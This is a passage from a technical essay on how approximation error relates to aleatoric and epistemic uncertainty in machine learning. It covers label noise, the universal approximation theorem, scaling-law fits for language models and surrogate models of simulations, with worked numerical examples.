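Computers have long used rules of this form to generate random-looking numbers, so the label noise added in most experiments is technically deterministic too. Someone with the generator's starting value could predict every flip. The noise still counts as aleatoric because the model sees only the image. Similarly, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treat a dice roll as aleatoric unless someone has measured its motion.

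### Where the substitution fails

A richer model class can remove misfit but not random noise. In the threshold example, a model with two thresholds would reduce the error rate from 30% to zero if the errors came from misfit, but it would still err on 30% of new labels if they came from random flips. An experimenter who uses random flips to represent approximation error therefore cannot study the main remedy for it, which is a richer model class.

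Random flips are also computationally easier to learn from than misfit can be. Suppose the model class consists of linear boundaries, and one of them classifies 99% of the examples correctly. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2006 that finding a linear boundary that gets even 51% right is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method exists. But efficient algorithms are known for the case where the wrong labels are random flips at a constant rate below one half. The problem is hard when the exceptions have a structure that misleads the learner, as they can under misfit.

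Another difficulty is that large networks can memorise noisy labels. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is a simple model of this. In the noisy threshold problem, where 30% of labels are flipped, it makes no errors on its training data. With plenty of data, it errs on 42% of new labels, while the best threshold errs on 30%. The 42% arises because the rule is wrong whenever either the copied label or the new label is flipped, but not both (2 · 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.42).

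Memorising also causes label noise to be counted as epistemic uncertainty. Each nearest-neighbour model assigns probability 1 to a single label, so the average entropy of the predictions is zero. But models built from separate samples disagree. At an input whose true label is 1, about 70% of them predict 1 and 30% predict 0. Gal's formula then gives a total entropy of 0.611, all of it due to disagreement. The model here can represent everything. When a model is too simple, the opposite error occurs and its misfit is counted as aleatoric.

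A model trained on noisy labels and tested on clean ones is scored against a different label distribution from the one it was trained on. If an experimenter redraws 20% of the labels in a 10-class problem uniformly from all 10 classes, the correct prediction for a noisy label gives the original class 82%. A forecaster that gives the original class 99% and divides the rest equally among the other classes would have a higher expected log loss on noisy labels but a lower one on clean labels.

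| Expected log loss | On noisy labels | On clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who reports 82% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Forecaster who reports 99% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster has estimated the noise perfectly but looks much too cautious on the clean test, where the second does better despite having ignored the noise. Neither result is much evidence of how good an aleatoric estimate is, because the test data lack the noise that the estimate describes. In effect, the distribution of outcomes has changed between training and use.

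Collier and colleagues compared their method with co-teaching on CIFAR-10, measuring accuracy on clean labels and log loss on noisy ones. Their method models the noise at each input. Co-teaching, an older method, trains two networks that pick out probably clean examples for each other. Accuracy was almost the same, at 85.9% for their method and 85.7% for co-teaching, but log loss was 1.10 for their method and 2.51 for co-teaching. Co-teaching had learned the classes about as well, but its probabilities described the noisy labels poorly.

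### Repeated labels and larger models

The most direct way to separate noise from misfit is to collect several labels for the same input. As with repeated measurements in regression, independent labels will sometimes disagree if the outcome is random, but will all agree if it is deterministic, even where the model is wrong.

CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues released in 2019, provides about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. This is enough to estimate roughly how random the labels for a single image are. If 82% of people would choose one class, the observed share among 50 labels has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

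Two labels per input are enough to estimate the average over a dataset. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Kotelevskii and Panov derive the aleatoric part of the risk under this score, which is

1 − Σ p(y)²,

where p(y) is the true probability of class y. This is also the probability that two independent labels for the same input disagree. The share of inputs whose two labels differ therefore estimates the lowest Brier score that any model could reach. Whatever a model's score exceeds it by is epistemic uncertainty in the broad sense, including approximation error.

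For the two threshold problems, we assume the model outputs the best single probability on each side of its threshold. In the problem with misfit, it outputs 0% below 0.3 and 4/7, or about 57%, everywhere above.

| | Misfit: label is 1 only between 0.3 and 0.7 | Noise: step at 0.3, with 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the best threshold | 30% | 30% |
| Where the errors fall | all above 0.7 | everywhere |
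| Brier score of the model | 0.343 | 0.420 |
| Two labels for one input disagree | never | 42% of the time |
| Excess over the lowest possible score | 0.343 | 0 |
| Error rate with two thresholds | 0% | 30% |

The model with misfit has a better Brier score than the model with noise, but repeated labels show that all of the misfit model's loss is avoidable.

The method works only if the people providing the labels see the same information as the model and make independent errors. In the low-resolution experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, people labelling the original digits would nearly always agree, even though the shrunken images that the network received were ambiguous. If everyone confuses the same two species of bird, the labels will be consistent but wrong, and collecting more of them won't reveal the error. Relabelling also can't measure noise that an experimenter added by flipping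 labels, because asking people again gives the clean label rather than a second draw of the noise.

When repeated labels are too expensive, an analyst can train a larger model and check whether the loss on new data falls. Training loss is unsuitable for this check because a larger model can always reduce it by memorising. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the depth of the trees in their forest and the width of their small networks, the aleatoric estimates fell considerably, although accuracy hardly changed. The forest with the shallowest trees also had poorly calibrated probabilities, which suggests that part of its apparent noise was misfit. The fall in the estimates alone would not have shown this, since Alamri and colleagues found that wider networks can underestimate the true noise when data is scarce.

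If a larger model does better on new data, at least part of the apparent noise was avoidable. If it does no better, the apparent noise may be real, or the larger model may still be unable to represent the right function or have too little data to find it. For example, a much larger network trained on the first 35 numbers of Hüllermeier's sequence would probably predict the next one no better than chance. However, if feeding 156 into the process twice gave 74 both times, that would be strong evidence that the process is not random.

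## Does universal approximation make the error negligible?

The usual remedy for a poor fit is to try a larger network. This advice is supported by the universal approximation theorem, which states that, under mild conditions, some network approximates the true function to any desired accuracy. Researchers who leave approximation error out of their analysis usually cite this theorem as the reason.

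### What the theorem guarantees

A network with one hidden layer of N units computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + θ_N),

where σ is the activation function, a fixed curve that each unit applies to a weighted sum of the inputs. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, allowed σ to be any continuous function that approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. For every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, Cybenko proved, some sum of this form is within ε of f at every point of the cube. The order matters here. One first picks the error ε, and only then does a network exist that achieves it. The proof puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

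If f jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous network must be off by at least ½ somewhere near the jump. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, therefore used a weaker sense of closeness for discontinuous functions. For practically any function, any distribution of inputs and any ε > 0, some network differs from the function by more than ε with probability below ε. If the inputs are bounded and the function has a finite mean square, some network also makes the mean squared difference as small as one likes. This second result is the relevant one for uncertainty, because approximation error under squared loss is the mean squared difference between f* and h*.

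Later work showed that a continuous activation function σ qualifies if and only if it is not a polynomial. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) gives a direct proof, and *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) credits the result to Leshno. The common activation function ReLU, max(0, z), therefore qualifies, but squaring does not. A sum of squared linear functions is a quadratic however many units there are. In the sine example, the best quadratic is the same straight line as before, so a network of squaring units would have an approximation error of 0.196 at any width.

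For classifiers, Cybenko proved that some network misclassifies as small a share of the input space as one likes. The theorem doesn't determine where those mistakes fall, so it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular prediction is reliable.

### The case for leaving it out

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz assume in a single sentence that approximation uncertainty is negligible. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) call the gap between f* and h* "usually negligible" for over-parameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples, because such networks can represent so many functions. Their formal proposition is that the gap is zero if f* belongs to the hypothesis class. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that f* belongs to the class, which is the point at issue.

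Huang and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the prediction. A gap that is the same in every training run adds nothing to that variance, so their method would leave the gap out even if it were large.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that for very flexible methods such as nearest neighbours and deep networks, h* ≈ f* "can safely be assumed". They add that uncertainty about h* remains and tends to be high for such methods when data are sparse. Gopal (2021) more cautiously writes in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* that high-capacity models remove "a large part of" the approximation uncertainty, and still lists underfitting as one cause of wrong aleatoric estimates.

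*JUCAL* gives the most explicit defence of treating the error as negligible, in reply to *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025). That paper describes two schools that disagree about a line fitted to quadratic data, one of which counts the misfit as aleatoric and the other as epistemic. *JUCAL* cites the universal approximation theorem to argue that the inconsistency vanishes for sufficiently expressive models. This is correct in the limit, because if h* equals f*, there is no misfit for the two schools to disagree about.

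Hornik and colleagues, who proved a universal approximation theorem, concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Having too few hidden units causes approximation error. They also wrote that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires, and they left the effect of the number of inputs to later work.

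### Networks that fit random labels

The theorem doesn't show that networks of ordinary size are flexible enough, but experiments seemed to. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the relabelled data. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time. The table gives their results without regularisation. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, while Inception and AlexNet are designed for images.

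| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 100% | 52.4% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 100% | 50.5% |

On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

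Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The network projects the points onto a line, which takes d parameters, so that no two land in the same place. Each of n units then switches on just before one of the points. Going from left to right, one can set each unit's output weight to correct the remaining error at its point, because later units are still off there. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 numbers, this takes about 103,000 parameters. All four networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

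Fitting a finite sample is much easier than approximating a function over its whole domain. The MLPs and the Inception network all fitted the true training labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images differed by more than 30 percentage points. We can therefore infer almost nothing from perfect training accuracy about how close a network is to f*.

The random labels also separate approximation error from estimation error. The best prediction for every image is 10% for each class, and a network with all its weights at zero makes exactly that prediction, so the approximation error is zero. Its expected log loss is 2.30. A network that has memorised the training labels and gives 99% to one class on each new image has an expected log loss of 6.12. The excess of 3.82 is all estimation error, and it arises because the class of networks is rich enough to fit the noise.

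*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the networks do not form a simple class in practice, because they fit the random training labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that expressivity alone does not explain why networks do well on new data. The experiments support the claim that large networks can represent a great deal, but anyone who relies on that flexibility also has to explain what keeps estimation error low.

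### How large a network?

The classic answer depends on the number of inputs d and the smoothness s of the function, meaning that its derivatives up to order s exist and stay below a fixed bound. Divide the unit cube into small cubes with sides of length δ. There are δ^(−d) of them. Within each one, a polynomial of degree s − 1 matches the function with an error of about δ^s. For an error of ε the side must be about ε^(1/s), so the number of cells, and roughly the number of parameters, is

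ε^(−d/s).

With 10 inputs and s = 2, the number of parameters scales as ε^(−5), where ε is the largest error at any point. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.1 requires 100,000 parameters and an error of 0.05 requires 3.2 million, or 32 times as many. Halving the mean squared error requires only about 5.7 times as many.

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that no method can beat the rate achieved by cutting the cube into cells for all s-smooth functions if its parameters vary continuously with the function. Yarotsky later found that very deep ReLU networks can do better by letting the weights jump when the function changes slightly, which at best halves the exponent. For one hidden layer, *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* gives a bound of order ε^(−d), which is the rate for s = 1. With 10 inputs, halving ε multiplies that bound by 1,024.

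These rates are for the worst function in the class, and many functions are far easier to approximate. The same paper shows that a network with a fixed number of hidden units can approximate any polynomial of total degree k to any accuracy. For a cubic in 10 inputs, 286 units are enough.

Barron proved a more general result of this kind in 1993. Write the function as a sum of waves, and let C be the sum of their sizes, each multiplied by its frequency. If C is finite and the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, some network with N sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most

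(2rC)² / N.

The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent, so doubling the number of units halves the bound however many inputs there are. For the sine curve on [−π, π], C = 1 and r = π, so the bound is 39.5/N. This falls below the straight line's error of 0.196 only at 202 units, though a real network would need only a handful to get below that error. For a sine wave with ten times the frequency, the bound is 100 times as large.

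Barron's rate does not contradict the worst-case one, because the condition on C becomes stricter as the number of inputs, d, grows. Any function with about d/2 + 2 continuous derivatives meets the condition, which is 7 derivatives for 10 inputs. With s close to d/2, the worst-case formula ε^(−d/s) becomes roughly ε^(−2), the same as Barron's rate. C can also grow exponentially with d, so the constant in Barron's rate can depend heavily on the dimension even though the exponent does not.

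Depth helps with some functions that are hard for shallow networks. Telgarsky's example starts with a tent, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU units can compute it:

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

Applying the tent to its own output gives two tents, and each further application doubles the number. With ten layers and 20 units in all, the network computes a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it needs at least 1,023 units to compute the same zigzag. Telgarsky proved that a shallow network with far fewer units cannot closely approximate it.

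So the network size that makes approximation error negligible depends on the function, which is unknown. The worst-case rate is far too pessimistic for photographs. With 3,072 inputs and s = 2, it implies that halving the error would take 2¹⁵³⁶ times as many parameters, and networks would never have worked. The functions that matter in practice must have a lot of structure that networks can use. The theorem doesn't determine how much, so it has to be measured, for instance by fitting scaling laws.

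### Can training find the network?

Gradient descent can fail to learn a function that a network can easily represent. The standard example is parity, which extends the XOR problem to more inputs. Each input is a string of d bits, coded as −1 or +1, and the label is the product of the bits in some unknown subset. A network with about d hidden units can compute any such product, because the product depends only on how many bits in the subset are −1.

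Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah explained in 2017 why training fails. Under squared loss, the gradient for one weight is

E[h(x) g(x)] − E[y g(x)],

where g(x) is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Only the second term depends on the labels. There are 2^d possible parity functions, and any two of them are uncorrelated. By the same rule that makes the energies of a signal's frequencies add up to its total energy, the squares of the second term, summed over all the parities, equal E[g(x)²]. For a typical parity, then, the square is only E[g(x)²]/2^d.

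With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is about 1/33,000 of the typical size of g. Training estimates gradients from batches of examples, and a batch would need about a billion examples for this signal to match the sampling noise. In the paper's experiments, networks made no progress at around 30 bits.

Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits are in the subset, so Gaussian elimination finds the subset from little more than 30 examples. A network trained on a stream of fresh examples instead keeps predicting a probability near 50% for every input. Its loss is 0.693, although the labels contain no randomness and the approximation error is zero. All of this loss is optimisation error. A user could not tell its predictions from those of the logistic regression on XOR.

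Parity on many bits is an extreme case, since knowing all but one of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label. Gradient descent usually succeeds when the label depends on only two or three bits, and in most practical problems a partial solution improves predictions much more than it does for parity. But the example shows that the trained network need not be close to f* just because some network represents f*.

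### What a larger class costs

A large enough network can make approximation error negligible, but in the classical theory a larger network also has a larger estimation error. For s-smooth functions of d variables, the squared approximation error of a class with N parameters falls like N^(−2s/d), while the estimation error grows like N/n, where n is the number of examples. The table sets all constants to 1, with d = 10 and s = 2.

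| Parameters N | Approximation error | Total with 10,000 examples | Total with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| 374 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.163 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 1.025 | 0.035 |

With 10,000 examples the best size is about 374 parameters, and with a million it is about 10,000. In both cases approximation error makes up 71% of the total. This is no accident of the chosen constants. Let the total be A·N^(−a) + B·N/n. Setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives

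estimation error = a × approximation error,

whatever A, B and n are. Here a = 2s/d = 0.4, so approximation error is 1/1.4 of the total. At Barron's rate a is 1, and the two are equal. An analyst who picks the best class size for the available data will therefore have an approximation error at least as large as the estimation error in both settings. It shrinks as data accumulate, but never becomes negligible next to the epistemic uncertainty that the analyst does report.

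Modern networks do not behave like this. The small Inception network had 33 parameters for every training image, which should make N/n far too large for it to generalise, yet it reached 86% accuracy on new images without any explicit regularisation. Parameter count is evidently the wrong way to measure the error that comes from using a larger network. Training somehow keeps the network away from most of the functions it could represent, so the relevant class is smaller than the one in the theorem.

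### From approximation error to estimation bias

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues point to gradient descent. When a linear model has more coefficients than examples, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. To see the effect on the error, suppose an outcome with variance 1 is an exact linear function of 1,000 independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance 1. There is no noise, the model class contains the true function, and training on 250 examples reaches zero training error.

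The 250 examples determine the coefficient vector in only 250 of its 1,000 directions, and gradient descent leaves its components in the other 750 at zero. If the inputs are normally distributed, the trained predictor captures a quarter of the variance of new outcomes on average, and its mean squared error is 0.75. Averaged over many training sets, each coefficient is a quarter of its true value. The squared bias is therefore 0.75² = 0.5625, and the variance is the remaining 0.1875. Since the approximation error is zero, all of the 0.5625 is estimation bias.

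The usual estimates would miss all of the 0.75. If the members of an ensemble all start from zero weights and train on the same 250 examples, they reach the same solution, so their disagreement is zero. A noise variance learned from the training errors is also zero. Members that started from different random weights would disagree, but the amount would depend on the size of those weights and be unrelated to the size of the error.

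Explicit regularisation restricts training further. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, stopped the small AlexNet from fitting random labels, though Inception and the MLPs still fitted them. A formula that Huang and colleagues use for very wide networks shows how such a penalty acts. It splits the training outcomes into patterns, smooth ones with large eigenvalues and rapidly varying ones with small eigenvalues. With a penalty λ and n examples, the average network learns a fraction

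κ / (κ + λn)

of a pattern with eigenvalue κ. If λ is 0.01, a smooth pattern with κ/n = 0.09 comes through at 90% of its true size and a fast one with κ/n = 0.001 at only 9%. Every network in an ensemble has the same tendency, so averaging does not restore the missing part. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent learns the fast patterns last.

On this basis, Jiménez and colleagues take a middle position, in which estimation bias replaces approximation error as the concern for deep networks. They also find this bias in Bayesian networks, where the prior on the weights acts as a regulariser, and in Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrap ensembles, which regularise by design. *JUCAL* concedes much of this, stating that over-regularised deep ensembles usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

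Whether the neglected error counts as approximation error or estimation bias depends partly on how the model class is defined. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues describe weight decay as equivalent to a hard limit on the total size of the weights. Suppose the truth is y = x on [−1, 1], and weight decay shrinks the fitted slope to 0.9. The resulting loss of 0.0033 is estimation bias if the class contains all lines through the origin, but approximation error if it contains only those with a slope of at most 0.9. The trained predictor is the same in both cases, and so are the uncertainty estimates that omit this loss.

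Identifying the gap as estimation bias does help an analyst choose a remedy. The analyst can weaken the penalty, train for longer or collect more data, and need not look for a new architecture. In the problem with 1,000 inputs, another 750 examples would remove the error entirely, whereas no amount of data would help a straight line follow a sine curve. But more data may not be enough unless the penalty also shrinks as the dataset grows. In the formula for wide networks, κ grows in proportion to n, so if λ stays at 0.01, the fast pattern remains at 9% however many examples are added.

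Jiménez and colleagues also concede more than the theorem supports when they write that approximation error will vanish. It vanishes over a sequence of ever larger networks, but a practitioner trains one network of fixed size. The concession is probably harmless for their own test curve, which has a single input. When the function is unknown and has many inputs, however, they are assuming that the network is large enough to make the error negligible.

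The dispute that Kirchhof and colleagues described therefore still applies to expressive models. A large network trained with a fixed penalty misses part of f* even with unlimited data. One school would call the resulting error aleatoric because more data would not remove it, and the other would call it epistemic because a weaker penalty would remove it.

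## How large is approximation error in trained networks?

Researchers can't directly measure the gap between f* and h* for a large network, because both functions are unknown. But they can train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and estimate where the loss would level off. They have done this most thoroughly for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Models that imitate computer simulations provide a second kind of evidence. The simulations have almost no noise, so most of the error left after training on plenty of data must be misfit.

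### The terms of a scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They summarised the final losses in a formula known as a scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants fitted to the results. The loss is the average log loss per token, in nats.

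They derive the formula by splitting the risk much as learning theory does. E, which they call the entropy of natural text, is the risk of f*. A/N^α is the approximation error, the gap in risk between f* and the best transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with N parameters. B/D^β covers the estimation and optimisation errors together, since each model sees a finite sample and passes over it only once.

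Guided by these results, they trained Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their published constants, the model term is 406.4/(7·10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 nats and the data term is 410.7/(1.4·10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163 nats.

These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from a figure, reading each loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the same formula. Their constants differed because the original optimiser had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed, and because the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

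The table applies each set of constants to Chinchilla.

| Constants | E | Model term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 |
| Original, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| Replication | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Replication, outliers included | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 |

The model term barely changes, while the data term varies by a factor of four and E by 0.2 nats. This makes sense because the fit estimates the model term from how the loss changes with model size, which the experiments varied widely. E is the value the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data, and no experiment comes close to that.

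On these figures, approximation error is about 4% of Chinchilla's loss, which means f* would typically give the actual next token about 8% more probability than the best transformer of Chinchilla's size. The error is small compared with the entropy of text, but in the replication it is slightly larger than the data term.

### Why the two terms stay comparable

The similar size of the two terms follows from how developers choose the size of a model. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a 1% larger model has to make do with about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the model term by α percent of its value and raises the data term by β percent of its value. At the size with the lowest loss, known as the compute-optimal size, the two changes cancel:

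α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

The model term's share of the reducible loss (everything above E) is therefore β/(α + β), which is 51% with the replication's constants and 45% with the original published ones. Neither term is negligible unless one exponent is much larger than the other. Classical theory gave a similar balance for the best class size on a fixed dataset, but with assumed exponents rather than exponents estimated from trained networks.

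With the replication's constants, α times the model term is 0.0283 for Chinchilla and β times the data term is 0.0275, so the model is very close to the optimum. With the original published constants, they are 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, even though Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 and their other two methods supported that choice. The replication's fit implies about 20.

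More computation doesn't change the shares, because both terms shrink at the same rate along the optimal path. With the replication's constants, ten times as much computation lowers each term by about a third, and halving them takes about 49 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory predicts an exponent of 1/2 for the approximation error of two-layer networks. The measured exponent is about 0.35, so approximation error falls more slowly than that theory would suggest.

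### What the fit cannot separate

The formula assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this by estimating how the benefit of a larger model changes with the amount of data. Under the Chinchilla formula it should not change at all. They found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict. They therefore propose

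loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. On 134 training runs of their own, the best k was 0.31. For three much larger runs that they had held out, the new formula's predictions were off by 0.7% on average and the Chinchilla formula's by 5.2%.

The estimated approximation error depends heavily on the choice of formula. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well within the range of those runs, both formulas predict a loss of 2.64 nats with the constants that Videau and colleagues report. The approximation error is the loss predicted as D grows without limit, minus E.

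| | Chinchilla formula | Formula with k = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Approximation error | 0.44 | 1.12 |
| Error due to limited data | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The new formula reassigns about 0.6 nats of loss from the entropy of text to approximation error. At the compute-optimal size, approximation error would make up 79% of the reducible loss, compared with 48% under the Chinchilla formula. If the new formula is right, using the Chinchilla formula would mean treating a large amount of avoidable error as irreducible.

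But better predictions do not prove that the new value of E is right. On another set of runs, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03, and Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text has almost no entropy. A low k makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly at large scales, which affects the fit in much the same way as a higher E. None of their runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it divides between E and the reducible part. On the original Chinchilla runs, the best k was 0.77, E was 1.85 instead of 1.91, and the two formulas predicted about equally well. The Chinchilla estimates are therefore less sensitive to the choice of formula.

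Even within one formula, quite different constants can fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs and then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the computation needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Part of this spread comes from the standard procedure, which missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. In an artificial example, though, two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of about 75.

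The advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens seems more reliable. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the recommended ratio was fairly robust to problems in the original analysis. However, the ratio depends only on the terms inside the brackets of the new formula, so it gives no information about k or E.

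Optimisation error is also hard to place. The derivation by Hoffmann and colleagues puts it in the data term, but in the fit, the term an error goes into depends on what makes the error shrink. If larger networks are easier to train, part of the optimisation error shrinks as N grows and goes into the approximation term. An error that stays the same at every network size and with any amount of data goes into the entropy term. This would include the error from any pattern in text that no transformer can represent. Haußmann and colleagues warn more generally that one cannot strictly separate the components of epistemic uncertainty in practice, since a different dataset can make training easier or harder and misspecification can affect the error at any sample size.

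Based on the fits, when developers divide their compute well between model size and training data, approximation error in language models of practical size is probably at least as large as the error due to limited data. The absolute size of the approximation error is much less certain.

### Which uncertain tokens can a larger model resolve?

A scaling law gives an average over all tokens. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, studied individual tokens, using a large model as a stand-in for f*. In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, "Sweden", so a model's uncertainty there reflects a lack of knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect model would be uncertain.

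They used text from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so that the large model could not have memorised it. They selected tokens for which a small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely options. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy on the same token was below about 0.2 bits, and aleatoric if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the small model's internal activations alone.

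With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the classifier ranked a resolvable token above an unresolvable one in 94% of comparisons. Ranking by the small model's own entropy was correct in 54%, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on Wikipedia still reached 82% on computer code and 79% on proceedings of the European Parliament. These results exclude tokens on which the large model's entropy fell between the two ranges. When Ahdritz and colleagues included such tokens in a test with LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 85% to about 75%.

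Another method needs no large model. It puts one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt, as if it came from another document, and then has the model predict the next token again. A model that lacks knowledge should copy the guess, while one that has learned that several continuations are possible should not. This method ranked tokens correctly in about 70% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but it failed on the Pythia family of models.

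The experiment shows that a larger model can remove much of the apparent noise in a smaller model's predictions, and that the smaller model's activations contain information about where this happens. It does not measure how much of the uncertainty is resolvable, because the researchers built test sets with equal numbers of tokens for each label. The scaling law gives a rough upper limit on the share of resolvable tokens. With the replication's constants, going from 7 to 65 billion parameters lowers the model term by about 0.10 nats per token. The entropy of each resolvable token in the experiment fell by at least 1.8 bits, or 1.25 nats. If all of the improvement came from tokens like these, they would make up at most about 8% of the text. Approximation error that looks small on average could therefore be large for names, dates and technical terms, which is where Ahdritz and colleagues mostly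 saw the two models differ.

The method also mislabels uncertainty as aleatoric when the large model lacks the same fact as the small one. Even when the large model resolves a token, the small model's uncertainty need not come from approximation error. The models within each family share their training data, but a larger network may learn more from the same text, so part of the difference could be estimation or optimisation error in the small one.

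### Simulations with almost no noise

Measuring approximation error in language models requires separating it from a large, unknown entropy. This problem almost disappears for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow computer simulations. A simulation returns practically the same output whenever it is given the same input, so the risk of f* is close to zero.

*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Quantum-mechanical calculations do this accurately but slowly, so researchers fit a simpler, faster model to the results and accept some misfit.

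For tungsten, the surrogate had 1,596 parameters and up to 129,853 training values. Because it was linear in its parameters, we can calculate the estimation error with the standard least-squares formula, using the misfit in place of the noise. This gives about 1,596/129,853, or 1.2%, of the squared misfit. The formula assumes that the misfit is about equally large everywhere, so the true figure may be a few times higher, but well over 90% of the expected squared error would still be approximation error. For an alloy of four metals, with 120 parameters and 43,250 training values, the same calculation gives 0.3%.

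Standard Bayesian regression includes almost none of this error in its predictive uncertainty if the analyst fixes the noise at its true, tiny value, because the posterior still narrows and the misfit can't be counted as noise. The excess log loss is larger when the noise is lower. In the sine example, the best line with the noise variance fixed at 0.04 has an excess log loss of 0.196/(2 · 0.04) = 2.45 nats. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same line and curve would give an excess of 245 nats.

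Swinburne and Perez propose a different way to find the spread of plausible parameters. For each training point, they look for the parameters that reproduce that point exactly with the smallest increase in total loss. No single set of parameters fits every point, so the solutions differ, and their spread reflects the misfit. They then draw parameters from a box containing all the solutions.

Suppose a line through the origin is fitted to a noiseless sine curve. The line that meets the curve at x has slope sin(x)/x, which falls from almost 1 near the origin to 0 at π. Lines with these slopes predict values from 0 to 1.57 at x = π/2, which includes the true value of 1. At x = π, they predict values from 0 to 3.14, with the true value of 0 at the edge. These ranges are very wide, but they don't shrink to nothing as data accumulate. The Bayesian posterior, by contrast, would exclude the true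 value at both inputs.

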